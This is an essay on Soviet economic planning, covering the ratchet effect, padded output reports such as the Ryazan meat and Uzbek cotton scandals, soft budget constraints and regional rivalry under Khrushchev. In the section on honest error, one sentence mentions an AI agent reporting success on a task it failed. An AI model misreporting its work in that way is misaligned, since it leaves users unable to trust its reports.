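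In a laboratory, the experimenter sets what each "factory" can do and so knows its true capacity. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had people in China play a game between firms and planners. Some were students, and others were managers who had faced the situation in their own work. Pay was five times higher in some sessions, and the instructions mentioned planners and managers in only some sessions.

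The players moved gradually, and never completely, towards a pooling equilibrium, in which productive firms produce the same as unproductive ones and the planner learns nothing from their output. Paying players five times as much made them significantly more strategic at the start. Instructions that mentioned planners and managers made the managers more strategic but had little effect on the students.

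People seem to need to learn to hide their capacity, and to learn faster when more is at stake and the situation is familiar. Soviet directors had years of practice and much more to lose than players in an experiment. But the players received money for acting in their own interest, so the experiment provides little evidence about directors who cared about the plan.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) examines workers who expect their employer to respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The study found a substantial ratchet effect when there was no competition in the labour market. Introducing competition almost eliminated the effect, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This is probably because workers can leave an employer who takes advantage of knowing their ability, and those who hide their ability can lose their jobs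 to others who don't.

A Soviet enterprise could not leave its ministry for one with a better record of keeping promises. Its workers could change factories, and did so even when coercion was at its worst. If the experiment is a good guide, the ratchet effect should have been weaker among workers than among directors. Researchers could try to check this against the factories' wage records.

Companies in market economies also set goals from past results, a practice that Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) call "incentive ratcheting". It doesn't always do the harm that the theory predicts. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, in *The Ratchet Effect*, studied high-level managers and executives using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after a good year, but managers who had done well then found their new targets easier to meet, especially where long-term commitments were more credible.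 Rising targets discourage effort only if they take away what managers have gained, and these firms apparently let them keep some of those gains.

### Was it a sensible rule?

Planners who lacked engineering norms, and whose superiors kept changing the plans, had few better starting points than last year's output. It was a single number that had already been collected, and it showed that the factory could make at least that much. Gregory and Harrison think the rule appealed to planners because it brought some order to a chaotic system.

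Roland and Szafarz (1990) treat a plan target as the planner's estimate of a capacity he cannot observe. They criticise earlier models for assuming that he adjusts this estimate mechanically from past results. They argue that models should instead give him "rational expectations", so that he uses everything he knows, including that directors have reasons to hold back. If such a planner sees an output of 80, he will suspect that the factory could make more.

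The planner's suspicion protects him from the director who is hiding 20 units, but it hurts the one who can make only 80. That director gets a target of 90, misses it and loses his bonus, and the factories that were counting on the last ten units go short. He would be better off understating what he can make, just as an honest director had to double his request for steel when the ministry halved every request.

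Planners could also have based each factory's target partly on the results of similar factories. IESE Insight, a business-school publication, recommends this to companies today because it makes a unit's target depend less on its own results from the year before. A director whose extra output barely raises his own target has little reason to hold it back. But the method needs several factories with similar machines and supplies, so a ministry could have used it more easily for brickworks than for a plant that was the only one of its kind.

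Most of the ratchet effect would disappear if directors wanted what the planner wanted and the planner knew it. They would make 100 units in the first year, and that figure would be an excellent guide to the next. If the first year had been unusually lucky, they would tell the planner, and he would believe them.

A planner with accurate figures would still be planning from the achieved level. Last year's output shows what a factory did with the steel and trucks it had, but not whether another factory would have done more with them. Even honest planners could therefore have carried forward a mistake like the haphazard initial allocation of vehicles.

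## How common were falsified output reports, and why did punishment not stop them?

The ratchet effect gave directors a reason to report less than their factories could make, but a director about to miss his target had a reason to exaggerate his output. Falling short by one percentage point in a month could cost him a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary. He could avoid this by padding his report, which was known as *pripiski* (literally "add-ons").

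A director who padded his output report usually needed someone else to keep quiet. If a mill reported 1,000 tons of steel and delivered 800, its customers would notice, because they needed the other 200 tons to meet their own targets. Padding was also a crime, since the law treated a false report as deceiving the state.

### Two sets of secret records

Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, used two sets of secret records to study padding between 1943 and 1962. Emigrants had mostly told earlier researchers that small lies were normal and large ones rare. The first set contains summaries of 59 trials that officials sent to Moscow. The courts held 160 such trials between October 1946 and June 1947, after the government issued a decree against padding in July 1946. The second set comes from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by Communist Party members. Its files contain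 101 cases of padding, 88 of which the investigators considered proven.

| | Trials | Party investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average number of people accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Average share of the plan that was false | 25% | 22% |
| Average loss to the state (rubles) | 124,000 | 1,675,000 |
| Average private gain (rubles) | 80,000 | 171,000 |

The average monthly wage was about 570 rubles in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961, so these were large sums. The sums are rough averages because many of the files gave no figure. Figures for private gains, for example, come from only 20 of the trials and 11 of the investigations.

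The most common fraud in industry was to count the next month's output toward the current month's target. A tank factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had met its target for August 1943 but did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September, it was still 44 percent short of that month's target. The regional party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up quietly. The factory again reported success and then won third prize in a national competition. Its workers knew it did not deserve the prize and grumbled, which probably exposed the fraud.

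In other cases the missing goods never appeared. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, although the buildings had no floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roofs.

Farms and the state offices that bought from them could both meet their targets with goods that did not exist. In November 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine took 680,000 rubles for 2,000 tons of potatoes, which they promised to deliver in the spring. They had no potatoes to deliver then, so they paid 1.4 million rubles to "buy back" what they had never delivered. The farms had met their sales target, and the buying office had recorded a purchase and a profitable resale. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and the industrial workers who were supposed to eat the potatoes did not get them.

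Frauds like the one in Ovruch involved more than twelve people on average, compared with five or fewer for the other kinds. Harrison argues that medium-sized conspiracies were the hardest to detect. One or two people could not cover all the places where a lie might show, while a large group was more likely to include someone who would talk. He found many cases with one or two people, some very large ones (up to 76 people), and fewer in the middle than he expected, and he infers that medium-sized groups escaped detection more often. This is plausible, but it depends on the sizes of all the conspiracies, including those that were never caught. His counts for the trials also add up to only 48 of the 59.

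### The frauds nobody caught

The party files contain about five cases a year, in a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. We cannot use them to estimate how common padding was, because they include only the frauds that somebody reported and Moscow chose to investigate. If a year had few cases, people might have padded less or covered for each other well.

Harrison tried to estimate how many frauds investigators missed. He started from a review of surveys in which 2 percent of scientists admitted to inventing data and 34 percent to lesser offences, a ratio of 1 to 17. If the same ratio held for Soviet managers, investigators caught a third of the serious frauds, and one detected case in twenty was minor, then for every 19 serious frauds and one minor fraud detected, there would have been 57 serious frauds and 969 minor ones in the economy. Investigators would therefore have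 caught about one minor fraud in a thousand.

The calculation shows how much such files could miss, but scientists are a poor basis for judging Soviet managers, and the one-third figure was an assumption. Stronger evidence that small frauds were common comes from former officials, who described them as routine, and from how few of them appear in the files.

The files are more informative about change over time. Party cases peaked during the war, again in 1952 and most sharply in 1960. Harrison concludes that these peaks were waves of fraud, which spread partly because managers copied one another. Stricter policing would have picked up smaller offences, but Harrison found that each additional case in a year went with an increase of more than 10 percent in the average value of the frauds. The commission also admitted that it had neglected warnings about padding in agriculture before 1961.

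The accuracy of Soviet growth figures depends on how much cheating varied from year to year. If managers overstated output by 5 percent every year, reported output would be too high but its growth rate would still be correct. The British economist Alec Nove proposed in 1956 that managers cheated about equally each year. The waves of cheating that Harrison found suggest otherwise, though he thinks they distorted the figures for particular years more than the long-run growth rate.

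### Meat and cotton

The wave of 1960 included a national scandal. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin, wanted the country to match American meat consumption by 1965, and chose the province of Ryazan, near Moscow, to lead the way. According to *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013), Ryazan's plan for 1959 was 51,000 tons of meat, but the provincial party pledged 75,000. A few days later an official came from Moscow and asked for 150,000, and Aleksei Larionov, the provincial party chief, agreed.

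In December 1959 Ryazan announced that it had produced the 150,000 tons, but the true figure was 60,000. Officials had seized livestock from farms and households, counted some deliveries more than once, and included meat they expected to receive later. The campaign left the province's collective farms with almost 350 million rubles of debt. Nobody in Ryazan faced criminal charges, but Larionov killed himself in September 1960, just before he was due to lose his post, and Khrushchev removed more provincial party chiefs over the following year than in any other purge after Stalin.

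Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar province whose equally domineering party chief also wanted to lead the country in meat production. Officials in Kirov padded their figures much less. Gorlizki attributes this to their weaker personal ties, which made them less willing to lie for each other. In Ryazan, most of Larionov's circle had known him for more than a decade. A comparison of two provinces cannot rule out other differences, but it suggests that pressure from above alone was not enough to produce a fraud the size of Ryazan's.

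The cotton affair lasted longer. In the late 1970s, planners wanted six million tons of raw cotton a year from Uzbekistan, the country's main supplier. *Qoralash*, Brown's conference paper on Soviet press coverage of the scandal, reports that the republic's leaders had falsified cotton figures for decades and defrauded Moscow of billions of rubles. The case involved thousands of party and state officials, according to *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (Cucciolla 2017). The purge that followed, from 1983 to 1989, was the largest in the Soviet Union after Stalin, according to *Lo scandalo del cotone* (Cucciolla 2023).

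Uzbeks soon came to resent the purge and compared it to Stalin's terror of 1937, and a general amnesty followed (Cucciolla 2017, *Legitimation through self-victimization*). Both the prosecutors and their critics had political reasons for their accounts, so the size of the fraud is less certain than its existence.

### Meeting the plan with higher prices

A director could also meet his target without reporting fictitious goods, by getting his prices raised. Most industrial targets were in rubles, because a factory that made many different products could not add them up in tons. A factory with a target of 10,000 rubles, for example, could make 1,000 parts at 10 rubles each, or get the price raised to 12.50 and make 800.

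Official prices were supposed to be fixed, but factories pushed them up by reporting higher costs or by introducing "new" products, which had no established price. Gregory and Harrison call this simulating productive effort. Only some of these methods were legal. When one customer objected to an illegal price, the supplier warned that it would remember the objection when he next placed an order. Factories could not raise prices without limit, because powerful customers complained to the Politburo and weaker ones to the state arbitration commission, and at some point arguing about prices took as much effort as making the goods.

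In 1934, the managers of an aircraft factory received a reprimand for poor-quality work and, days later, a reward for fulfilling the plan. This required no false reporting, because the plan was in rubles and the ruble total was a poor measure of what the air force wanted.

### Trials and reprimands

The authorities sometimes punished padding severely. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947, and sentenced four of them to death. In Harrison's regression on 50 of the trials, each additional defendant was associated with about five more months in prison for everyone, on average, after controlling for the size of the fraud, so the courts seem to have punished conspiracy as well as lying. Sentences were also about seven months longer for each doubling of the distance from Moscow, perhaps because managers near the capital had better connections or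 mattered more to the government. The evidence that bigger frauds led to longer sentences was weaker, partly because many trial summaries did not give the amount.

But this campaign was tiny and short, and by the summer of 1947 there were almost no new cases. The government could clearly imprison people in large numbers when it wanted to, since in 1948 Soviet courts sent more than 300,000 people to prison for six years or more for stealing state property.

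The state usually left the punishment of padding to the party, which was lenient. Four out of five party cases ended with the manager moving to another post or receiving a lighter penalty, such as a reprimand. Investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud or the number of people involved.

Punishment was lenient partly because superiors gained from the lies. A provincial party chief looked good when his factories met their targets, so he had little reason to expose them. Experienced managers were also scarce, and since all of them broke rules, it was hard to tell a loyal manager from a crook. The plan itself might also have been impossible to meet. Harrison points out that if Larionov had tried to meet his pledge honestly, by slaughtering more animals, Ryazan would have had even less meat in later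 years.

People who reported fraud often suffered retaliation from colleagues and bosses, so a director who lied about missing his target would probably face nothing worse than a reprimand. If he admitted missing it, he was sure to lose his bonus.

Adding inspectors did not stop false reports either. By 1940 the army had stationed more than 20,000 officers in arms factories, with the power to reject bad weapons. Harrison and Markevich (2008), in *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator*, found that these officers were strict about quality and seldom corrupt. In early 1934 they accepted 800 rifles from the Tula gun factory but none of its 106 machine guns. However, they often helped factories hide late deliveries. In 1944 an officer and a factory director jointly reported that the factory had met 101.5 percent of its April target, although both knew that some of the weapons had arrived in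 May. Harrison and Markevich explain this as a bargain in which the factory made better weapons, which the officers wanted as much as Stalin did, and the army kept quiet about the delay.

### Why harsher punishment did not work

Stalin's government punished ordinary workers far more often than managers, and this did not work well either. According to Gregory and Harrison, courts sentenced people 35.8 million times for all crimes between 1940 and mid-1955, and imprisoned 15.1 million. Many of these cases were for lateness, absence or leaving a job without permission.

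Most of the guilty still escaped conviction. In 1947, eight industrial ministries recorded almost a third of a million cases of workers deserting their jobs, but fewer than 55,000, about 16 percent, led to a conviction. Innocent people went to prison too. Under the 1940 law on absence, if a commuter bus broke down, everyone on it could be guilty of a crime.

Punishment deters people only if obeying the law lowers their risk of being punished. Suppose courts imprison 16 of every 100 guilty workers for three months, but also 6 of every 100 innocent ones. Breaking the law then raises a worker's risk of prison by 10 percentage points, which adds about nine days to the worker's expected time in prison. The more innocent workers the courts convict, the smaller this difference becomes.

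Workers and managers also protected each other. Managers ignored lateness to keep their workers' goodwill and under-reported it to the authorities, though they did pursue those who quit. Village police and courts sheltered young people who had run away from factories. Concealment took effort that people could have spent on production, and harsher penalties gave them more reason to conceal. The leadership responded by rewarding informers and giving officials quotas for arrests. Officials could fill these quotas by arresting people for trivial offences, which probably led to more false convictions.

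### If everyone had wanted the plan to succeed

Most padding was an incentive problem by the shared-goal test. Officials who cared only about feeding the country would have had no reason to sell the state the same butter twice, as some did in 1958, or to claim potatoes that did not exist. The same applies to the inflated harvests that Chinese officials later reported. The army's inspectors are harder to classify because they lied out of loyalty. They would have stopped only if they had also trusted Stalin to respond sensibly to a late delivery.

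Even honest people would have filed some wrong figures. In Hungary in the 1950s, officials used made-up numbers as placeholders when teaching barely numerate farmers to keep accounts, and a farmer could easily have left one in by mistake. Two honest inspectors might disagree about whether an apartment block that still needs painting is finished. Similarly, an AI agent that reports success on a task it has failed may be lying or mistaken, and its user may not be able to tell which.

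Shared goals would not have fixed the ruble target either. The aircraft factory's managers would have tried to build good aircraft instead of expensive ones, but a planner who saw only their ruble total still could not have told whether the aircraft were good.

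## Why were loss-making enterprises kept alive?

In a market economy, a firm that keeps spending more than it earns runs out of money, and its owners close or sell it. A Soviet enterprise in the same position usually stayed open because it could get the difference from its ministry or the state bank, though its director might lose his job.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term *soft budget constraint* in 1980. An enterprise has one if its managers expect somebody to rescue it when it makes a loss. This expectation causes most of the harm because it changes what managers do long before any rescue.

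### From rescue to empty shops

Kornai thought the state behaved like a parent, controlling its enterprises closely and wanting to insure them against failure. According to Gregory and Harrison, he traced a chain of effects from this, beginning with managers who had no reason to economise.

If a machine costs 100 rubles and will save a factory only 60, a firm that has to cover its own losses won't buy it. A director whose ministry covers the losses loses nothing by buying it, and the machine may help him meet a future target. The same reasoning applies to steel, cement and workers, so cost never limits his demand. When every director reasons this way, the economy runs short of nearly everything, however much it produces.

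Kornai believed that higher prices, which economists usually expect to end a shortage, would not end this one, because buyers who expect a rescue can pay any price. Stanislaw Gomulka, an early critic, replied in 1985 that shortages also required input prices to be more rigid than firms' budgets. Otherwise the extra money would just have pushed prices up. But nobody had convincingly explained why the state would hold input prices down.

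The argument was weakest in explaining shortages of consumer goods. Factories might bid without limit for machine tools because ministries covered their debts, but households bought different goods, and no ministry covered their debts. Kornai's answer was that factories also took goods meant for the shops and used them in production, which he called siphoning. When he wrote, there was little evidence of how much of this went on.

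### Good money after bad

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* that even a lender who cares only about profit may keep funding a bad project, so paternalism is not the only possible reason for a rescue.

Suppose a project costs 10 million rubles to start and another 10 million to finish, and will be worth 15 million when it is done. It loses 5 million overall, so a planner who knew this would never start it. But he finds out only after he has spent the first 10 million. Spending the second 10 million then brings in 15 million, a gain of 5 million, while stopping brings in nothing, so he rightly finishes the project.

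The manager knows from the start that the project is poor. He gains if it is completed, through his reputation, the perquisites of the job, or whatever he can divert for himself, but he wastes his effort if the planner stops it halfway. He therefore proposes it only if he expects the second payment. He does expect it, because he can work out that once the first payment has been spent, the planner will do better by finishing the project than by stopping it.

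Suppose ten proposals look alike to the planner. Six are good projects that cost 10 million, take one year and return 14 million. The other four are poor projects like the one above.

| What the planner does | Six good projects | Four poor projects | Total (million rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes every project | +24 | −20 | +4 |
| Stops the poor ones, to their managers' surprise | +24 | −40 | −16 |
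| Managers know he will stop them, so propose only good ones | +24 | 0 | +24 |

The planner would prefer the outcome in the third row, but he gets it only if managers believe he will stop poor projects. Once he has spent money on a poor project, he does better by finishing it. The ratchet effect arose from the same inability to keep a promise. Threatening managers with prison may not help either because, as Dewatripont and Maskin point out, the threat is not very credible if the planner needs the same manager to finish the project.

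In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, several small banks can deter poor projects when one large bank cannot. The first bank has nothing left after lending its 10 million, so a second bank would have to lend the 10 million needed to finish the project. The first bank can make the project more valuable by supervising it closely, but it supervises less because it would have to share the proceeds with the second. The second bank cannot see how much the first has supervised and expects little. If this lowers the project's value from 15 million to 8 million, nobody will lend the money to finish it. Managers foresee this and don't propose poor projects.

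The banks keep their discipline partly because information does not pass between them. Dewatripont and Maskin call their approach "quite 'un-Hayekian'" because it assumes that information flows better inside a hierarchy. A central lender can always find more money, if necessary by printing it, so a shortage of funds does not force it to stop lending. But the same discipline may lead small banks to turn away slow projects that would have been very profitable.

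A benevolent planner does worse in this model than a profit-seeking bank. Suppose that finishing a project would cost 10 million rubles and bring the treasury only 8 million, but would be worth another 4 million to the manager. The bank would refuse to fund it. The planner, who cares about everyone's welfare, would count all 12 million and finish it, so managers would have more reason to propose such projects.

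### How budgets became soft

The archives show that budgets softened, as Kornai argued, because the state overrode the market to gain control over resources. In the 1920s, most industry still had to cover its own costs. The Bolsheviks then introduced controlled prices and subsidies to build up heavy industry and prepare for war, and the army lobbied for this more than historians had realised. By the mid-1920s, the trusts that would later become ministries were already moving money from profitable factories to loss-making ones. The first five-year plan and the seizure of control over agriculture extended the practice to industry and investment as a whole.

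The government passed laws to make budgets hard again but quickly abandoned them. Gregory and Harrison conclude that the leaders thought the freedom to pursue their other aims was worth the loss of financial credibility. A government that wanted to move steel and money at short notice would have found it awkward to let a tank factory go bankrupt. In later decades, reformers in the Soviet Union and its allies tried again to make enterprises cover their own costs.

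Research on new weapons resembled Dewatripont and Maskin's model more closely. An offer of money in a field such as aviation attracted many designers and projects. Officials paid for long projects in instalments and checked progress at each stage. After a few instalments, they were willing to continue projects that they would have refused at the start if they had known how things would go. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison 2005) explains that officials used short instalments to limit how long a dishonest designer could take the money and do nothing. This was a sensible safeguard, but it left officials with half-finished projects that were too expensive to drop.

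Funders knew that designers were exploiting this. They avoided fixed funding rules, which unscrupulous designers would have learned to manipulate, and sometimes cut budgets somewhat arbitrarily. They never closed an establishment for making a loss, but they could bring in new managers and demote or punish the old ones. Designers covered for one another to protect themselves, but they also competed fiercely for funds. The model leaves out most of this bargaining.

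Construction had a similar problem. In the crisis years of 1931–32 and 1936–37, more than 15 percent of gross investment added to the stock of unfinished work. This may be less damning than it sounds, because when Gregory and Harrison wrote, nobody had compared the figure with unfinished construction in market economies.

### The work of getting a subsidy

The state did not cover losses automatically, so directors constantly fought for higher prices. To get a subsidy, a director had to persuade his ministry, which could choose to give the money to another factory, and then the officials who controlled budgets and credit. If these officials were strict, he could try to charge his customers more, passing the loss to an enterprise whose superiors were easier to persuade. Enterprises also illegally left bills unpaid, and the state bank eventually covered the debts.

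The state's tolerance also had limits. Kornai named foreign currency, social unrest and complaints from within the administration, and the archives confirm all three. Stalin personally controlled foreign exchange tightly, and the Politburo monitored complaints from below for signs of discontent among workers. A factory could probably get rubles to cover a loss much more easily than dollars for an imported machine.

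### Goods that never reached the shops

Extra money was useful to a director partly because planners had not already decided how he would spend it. He could use it to reward his workers, pay unofficial supply agents or buy things the planners had forgotten. Some of what he needed was on sale to the public. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim 2006) lists fuel, building materials, car parts, furniture and office supplies among the goods for which factories competed with households.

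Byung-Yeon Kim used Soviet records to estimate the scale of this siphoning. Kim compared the state's figures for shop sales with its surveys of what families had bought, since other buyers must have bought the rest. Between 1969 and 1990 the gap averaged 21.3 percent of retail sales of consumer goods, rising from 16 percent in 1969 to 26 percent in 1989.

| Share of shop sales missing from family budgets | 1980 | 1985 | 1989 |
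|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 36.0% | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| Furniture | 25.2% | 19.0% | 21.4% |
| Clothing and footwear | 10.5% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Food | 16.8% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| Tobacco | 43.5% | 46.1% | 52.9% |

Any error in the surveys affects the gap. Tobacco has the largest gap, and factories had little productive use for cigarettes, so part of it may come from smokers understating what they spent. The rise in the clothing gap is harder to explain this way, unless families' reporting became much less accurate within nine years.

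Enterprises did not use everything they took for production. Harrison and Kim distinguish loyal corruption, in which a director breaks the rules to fulfil the plan, from disloyal corruption, in which he breaks them for his own benefit. They argue that planners had good reason to overlook the first kind. After the mid-1970s, the government set easier targets, and directors needed less extra material to meet them. Harrison and Kim therefore expected siphoning to shift towards consumer goods, and the figures roughly match this.

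Siphoning was one of several causes of empty shops. Kim (2000) also found, in *Causes of repressed inflation in the Soviet consumer market*, that the subsidies that kept shop prices low grew from 4 percent of state spending in 1965 to 20 percent in the late 1980s. These subsidies left families with more money to spend and increased the budget deficit, so queues would probably have lengthened even if factories had bought nothing from the shops.

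### Shortages on purpose?

Before Kim's work, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) had abandoned Kornai's explanation because factories' excessive demand for inputs did not explain why shops were empty. In *Pervasive Shortages under Socialism*, they assumed that ministry officials and factory managers were self-interested. The state took the official profits, so officials and managers could gain only from bribes, which customers pay only when goods are scarce.

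Suppose that customers would buy 100 pairs of shoes at the official price of 10 rubles, but would pay 15 rubles a pair if there were only 50. A manager who makes 100 pairs collects no bribes. If he makes 50, he can collect 5 rubles a pair in bribes, or 250 rubles in all. If the state raises the official price to 12 rubles, he does best to make 40 pairs, which customers would buy for 16 rubles each. He then collects 4 rubles a pair in bribes, or 160 rubles in all. A higher official price can therefore reduce output, and the manager wants the price kept low.

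That last prediction fails. Soviet producers pressed for higher prices, which helped them meet their ruble targets, and Harrison and Kim report that researchers had yet to find any firm that asked for a lower one. Gregory and Harrison reject the bribery explanation for Stalin's period partly for this reason. They also point out that the early documents show leaders softening budgets to gain power over resources, with no sign that anybody created shortages to collect bribes. Kim's evidence also filled the gap that had made Kornai's account look doubtful.

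However, the detailed evidence on prices comes mostly from industrial suppliers, and much of it from the defence industry, so it is less informative about, say, a shoe factory in 1980. If disloyal corruption grew in the easier years after the mid-1970s, some managers may by then have been profiting from shortages much as Shleifer and Vishny described, even though bribery had not caused the shortages.

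### Rescuing an honest manager

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, managers know when their projects are poor and propose them anyway. If they shared the planner's goal, they would not propose the four poor projects, and the planner would not need a credible threat to deter them. By the shared-goal test, this is an incentive problem.

An honest manager can also misjudge a project. He may expect it to cost 10 million rubles and return 14 million, then discover halfway through that it needs another 10 million and will return 15 million. The planner should finish it, just as he should finish the dishonest manager's project. The accounts of the two projects would be identical, so frequent rescues are weak evidence about anyone's motives. Soviet officials started many projects without a feasibility study or a budget, so honest managers would have made such mistakes often. People who share ideals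 can still be too optimistic about borrowed money, as the debts of Israel's communal settlements, the kibbutzim, in the 1980s suggest.

If managers were honest, a strict rule against rescues would deter nobody, since nobody would propose bad projects on purpose. It would also waste 5 million rubles each time an honest mistake came to light.

A planner would also have to know which enterprises deserved rescuing, and Soviet accounts were a poor guide because official prices did not reflect scarcity. A mine that spent 10 rubles to dig a ton of coal and had to sell it for 8 made a loss, but closing it would have been a mistake if the coal was worth 15 to the power stations that burned it. A factory that made unwanted machines could show a profit if their official price was high enough. In the model, the planner eventually learns that the finished project is worth 15 million. Without market prices,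 as Mises had argued, a planner could not have worked out that value, and even an honest manager would not have known it.

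## Why did ministries and regions work against each other?

Even a ministry that never had to balance its books competed with other ministries for steel and imported machines. Soviet officials called it *departmentalism* when a ministry pursued its own interest at the expense of the whole economy, and *localism* when a region did the same.

### Making everything at home

Khrushchev described departmentalism in a note on the management of industry, quoted in *Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev's economic reforms* (Vinokurov and Guryanov, 2025). Each ministry, he wrote, tried to make everything for itself, wasting money and materials and using its machines and floor space badly. Goods travelled needlessly long distances, and similar loads passed each other in opposite directions. For example, one ministry's cement works might supply its own building site 1,000 kilometres away, while another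 ministry's site across the road from the works waited for cement from somewhere else.

Ministries had some reason to make their own parts. A ministry that got its bolts from another ministry's factory depended on people who lost little if the bolts came late. Bolts from its own small workshop cost more, but it could order the workshop to deliver. Ministries had the same reason to hoard, since a reserve in their own warehouses was safer than another ministry's promise to deliver.

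Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *M-form hierarchy with poorly-diversified divisions*, suggest that self-sufficiency also limited the harm ministries did to one another. If a ministry made its own bolts, other ministries could not hold up its production by withholding them. If so, some of the waste Khrushchev complained about came from ministries protecting themselves against one another.

### Changing sides with the job

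According to Gregory and Harrison, the members of the Politburo after 1930 agreed on the basic direction of policy but disagreed about what their own departments should get. The archives from this period contain no sign of the moderates and radicals that outside observers used to look for among Stalin's colleagues.

Two Soviet leaders changed their views when they changed jobs. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the campaign against "disloyal" managers as head of the party's control commission, but defended them ardently once Stalin made him minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich defended the interests of the whole economy while he headed the party committee that oversaw transport. As soon as he became transport minister, he demanded more rails and investment.

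These cases are good evidence that departmentalism did not depend on appointing selfish people, since each man had the same character and politics in both jobs. But there are only two cases, and the account of Kaganovich comes from an interview he gave long afterwards.

Stalin complained bitterly about officials who put their own branches first. He accused the minister of heavy industry of "selfishness" for wanting to spend the state's foreign currency to make up for his own failings, and he loathed the minister's deputy for turning the party into "a conglomerate of branch groups". But he held these men personally responsible for their branches, so an official who would be blamed for a steel shortage was bound to fight for more steelworks.

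Gregory and Harrison found few leaders who put the centre's interests above those of their own unit. One was the head of the Ukrainian party, who, unlike other regional secretaries, did not fight for lower grain targets. They link his silence to millions of deaths in Ukraine in the famine of 1932–33, and conclude that interests "were not less moral for being sectional". The famine had other causes, and Stalin might have ignored a protest. But a secretary who argued for his region, even for selfish reasons, could at least have reported that the grain was not there.

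### By branch or by region

A government can try to end such quarrels by dividing the economy differently. Suppose a steel mill in the north has 10 tons of steel to spare, and three users want it. Each ton is worth 1,000 rubles to the country if it goes to the steel ministry's own repair shop in the south, 2,000 if it goes to the tractor works next to the mill, and 3,000 if it goes to a tractor works in the south.

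| Who runs the mill | Who gets the steel | Worth to the country (rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| The steel ministry | Its own repair shop | 10,000 |
| A northern regional council | The tractor works next door | 20,000 |
| Someone who weighs all three claims | The southern tractor works | 30,000 |

Moving the mill from the ministry to the region ends the conflict between the mill and its neighbour but creates one between north and south. In this example the region does better than the ministry, though the ministry would have done better if the repair shop had needed the steel most. Putting all three users under one office would remove the boundary between them, but an office that covered the whole economy would have as many claims to settle as Stalin's Politburo did.

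Economists call an organisation divided by branch a U-form (unitary form) and one divided into similar regions an M-form (multidivisional form). Markevich and Zhuravskaya report that Maskin, Qian and Xu (2000) argued that the M-form can give managers better incentives because regions are easier to compare. If a hard winter cuts output by 5 percent in most regions, a region that loses only 2 percent has probably done well. A steel minister and a shoe minister can't be compared in this way. Qian, Roland and Xu (2006) belong to the same debate, in which economists weigh this advantage against the savings from large-scale production, which a U-form may exploit better.

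Comparing regional leaders by growth works well only if regions cannot affect each other's results. Suppose the north and the south would each grow by 10 percent. If the northern leader holds back steel that the south needs, growth falls to 9 percent in the north and 6 percent in the south. He then looks like the better manager, although the country has lost output. A leader whose region needs little from its neighbours is harder to hurt in this way.

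### The regional councils

In 1957 Khrushchev abolished most of the industrial ministries and replaced them with 105 regional economic councils, called *sovnarkhozy*, of which 68 were in Russia. Each council managed industry and construction in its region and drafted a regional plan together with Gosplan. It could also open and close enterprises and accept orders outside the state plan. Regional party secretaries, who had previously been responsible for farming but not for industry, now chose factory directors.

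Khrushchev wanted to break up the self-sufficient ministries and get regional officials to compete. On his travels, he told these officials that vigorous leaders would be promoted.

Localism soon became a problem. Councils illegally moved resources from projects that served several regions to purely local ones, and more deliveries between regions failed. Investment without central authorisation doubled. In 1960 the Tatar republic refused to cooperate with Bashkiria in exploiting oil fields on their border, which raised Bashkiria's costs.

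The government tried to stop this with a 1958 law that gave priority to deliveries between regions, followed by prosecutions and tighter limits on regional investment. In 1960 and 1961 it set up special bodies to coordinate the regions. These measures were not enough, and in September 1962 Khrushchev merged neighbouring councils into larger ones. This left fewer councils to come into conflict, but each had to understand the operations of more factories.

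Khrushchev then split the party organisation into separate industrial and agricultural branches in more than half of Russia's regions. The incumbent secretaries lost much of their power. Many of them were members of the party's Central Committee, which supported Leonid Brezhnev in removing Khrushchev in October 1964. Brezhnev restored the ministries in September 1965.

Some regional leaders regretted the end of the councils. In December 1964 the Leningrad party secretary Popov said that the system had fully justified itself and that its faults could be corrected. He may have been right, but like Ordzhonikidze and Kaganovich he was defending an arrangement that gave his own office more power.

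### Which regions gained

Because the reform began and ended within a few years, Markevich and Zhuravskaya could compare the same regions under both systems. They used data on 85 Russian regions from 1951 to 1967, including the careers of 237 party secretaries. They took industrial growth from official statistics, which exaggerated it but were the figures that leaders in Moscow saw.

Under the ministries, a region's industrial growth had no significant effect on its secretary's career. Under the councils, from 1958 to 1964, secretaries of faster-growing regions were more likely to be promoted and less likely to be demoted. Markevich and Zhuravskaya's regression gives an estimate of about 4.5 points for an extra 4 percentage points of growth. They calculate that each of the two chances changed by about 5 points, but the regression scores a promotion as 1 and a demotion as −1, so its estimate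 should be the two changes added together. Even that is a large effect, because only about 5 percent of secretaries were promoted and about 6 percent demoted in a typical year.

Next they asked which regions did well under this competition. They measured each region's diversification as 1 − Σ*s*², where *s* is the share of workers in each of 34 sectors. A region with four equal sectors would score 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75, while a region with 70 percent of its workers in one sector and 10 percent in each of three others would score 0.48. Most Russian regions scored around 0.91, and the lowest scored 0.78.

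During the reform, more diversified regions grew faster than specialised ones. A difference of one standard deviation in the score (0.023) went with a difference of about half a percentage point in annual growth, or 3.2 points over the whole period. The method compares each region with itself in other years and removes whatever affected all regions in the same year. The result also held when 1963 and 1964 were left out for the regions where Khrushchev had split the party, and when any single region was dropped.

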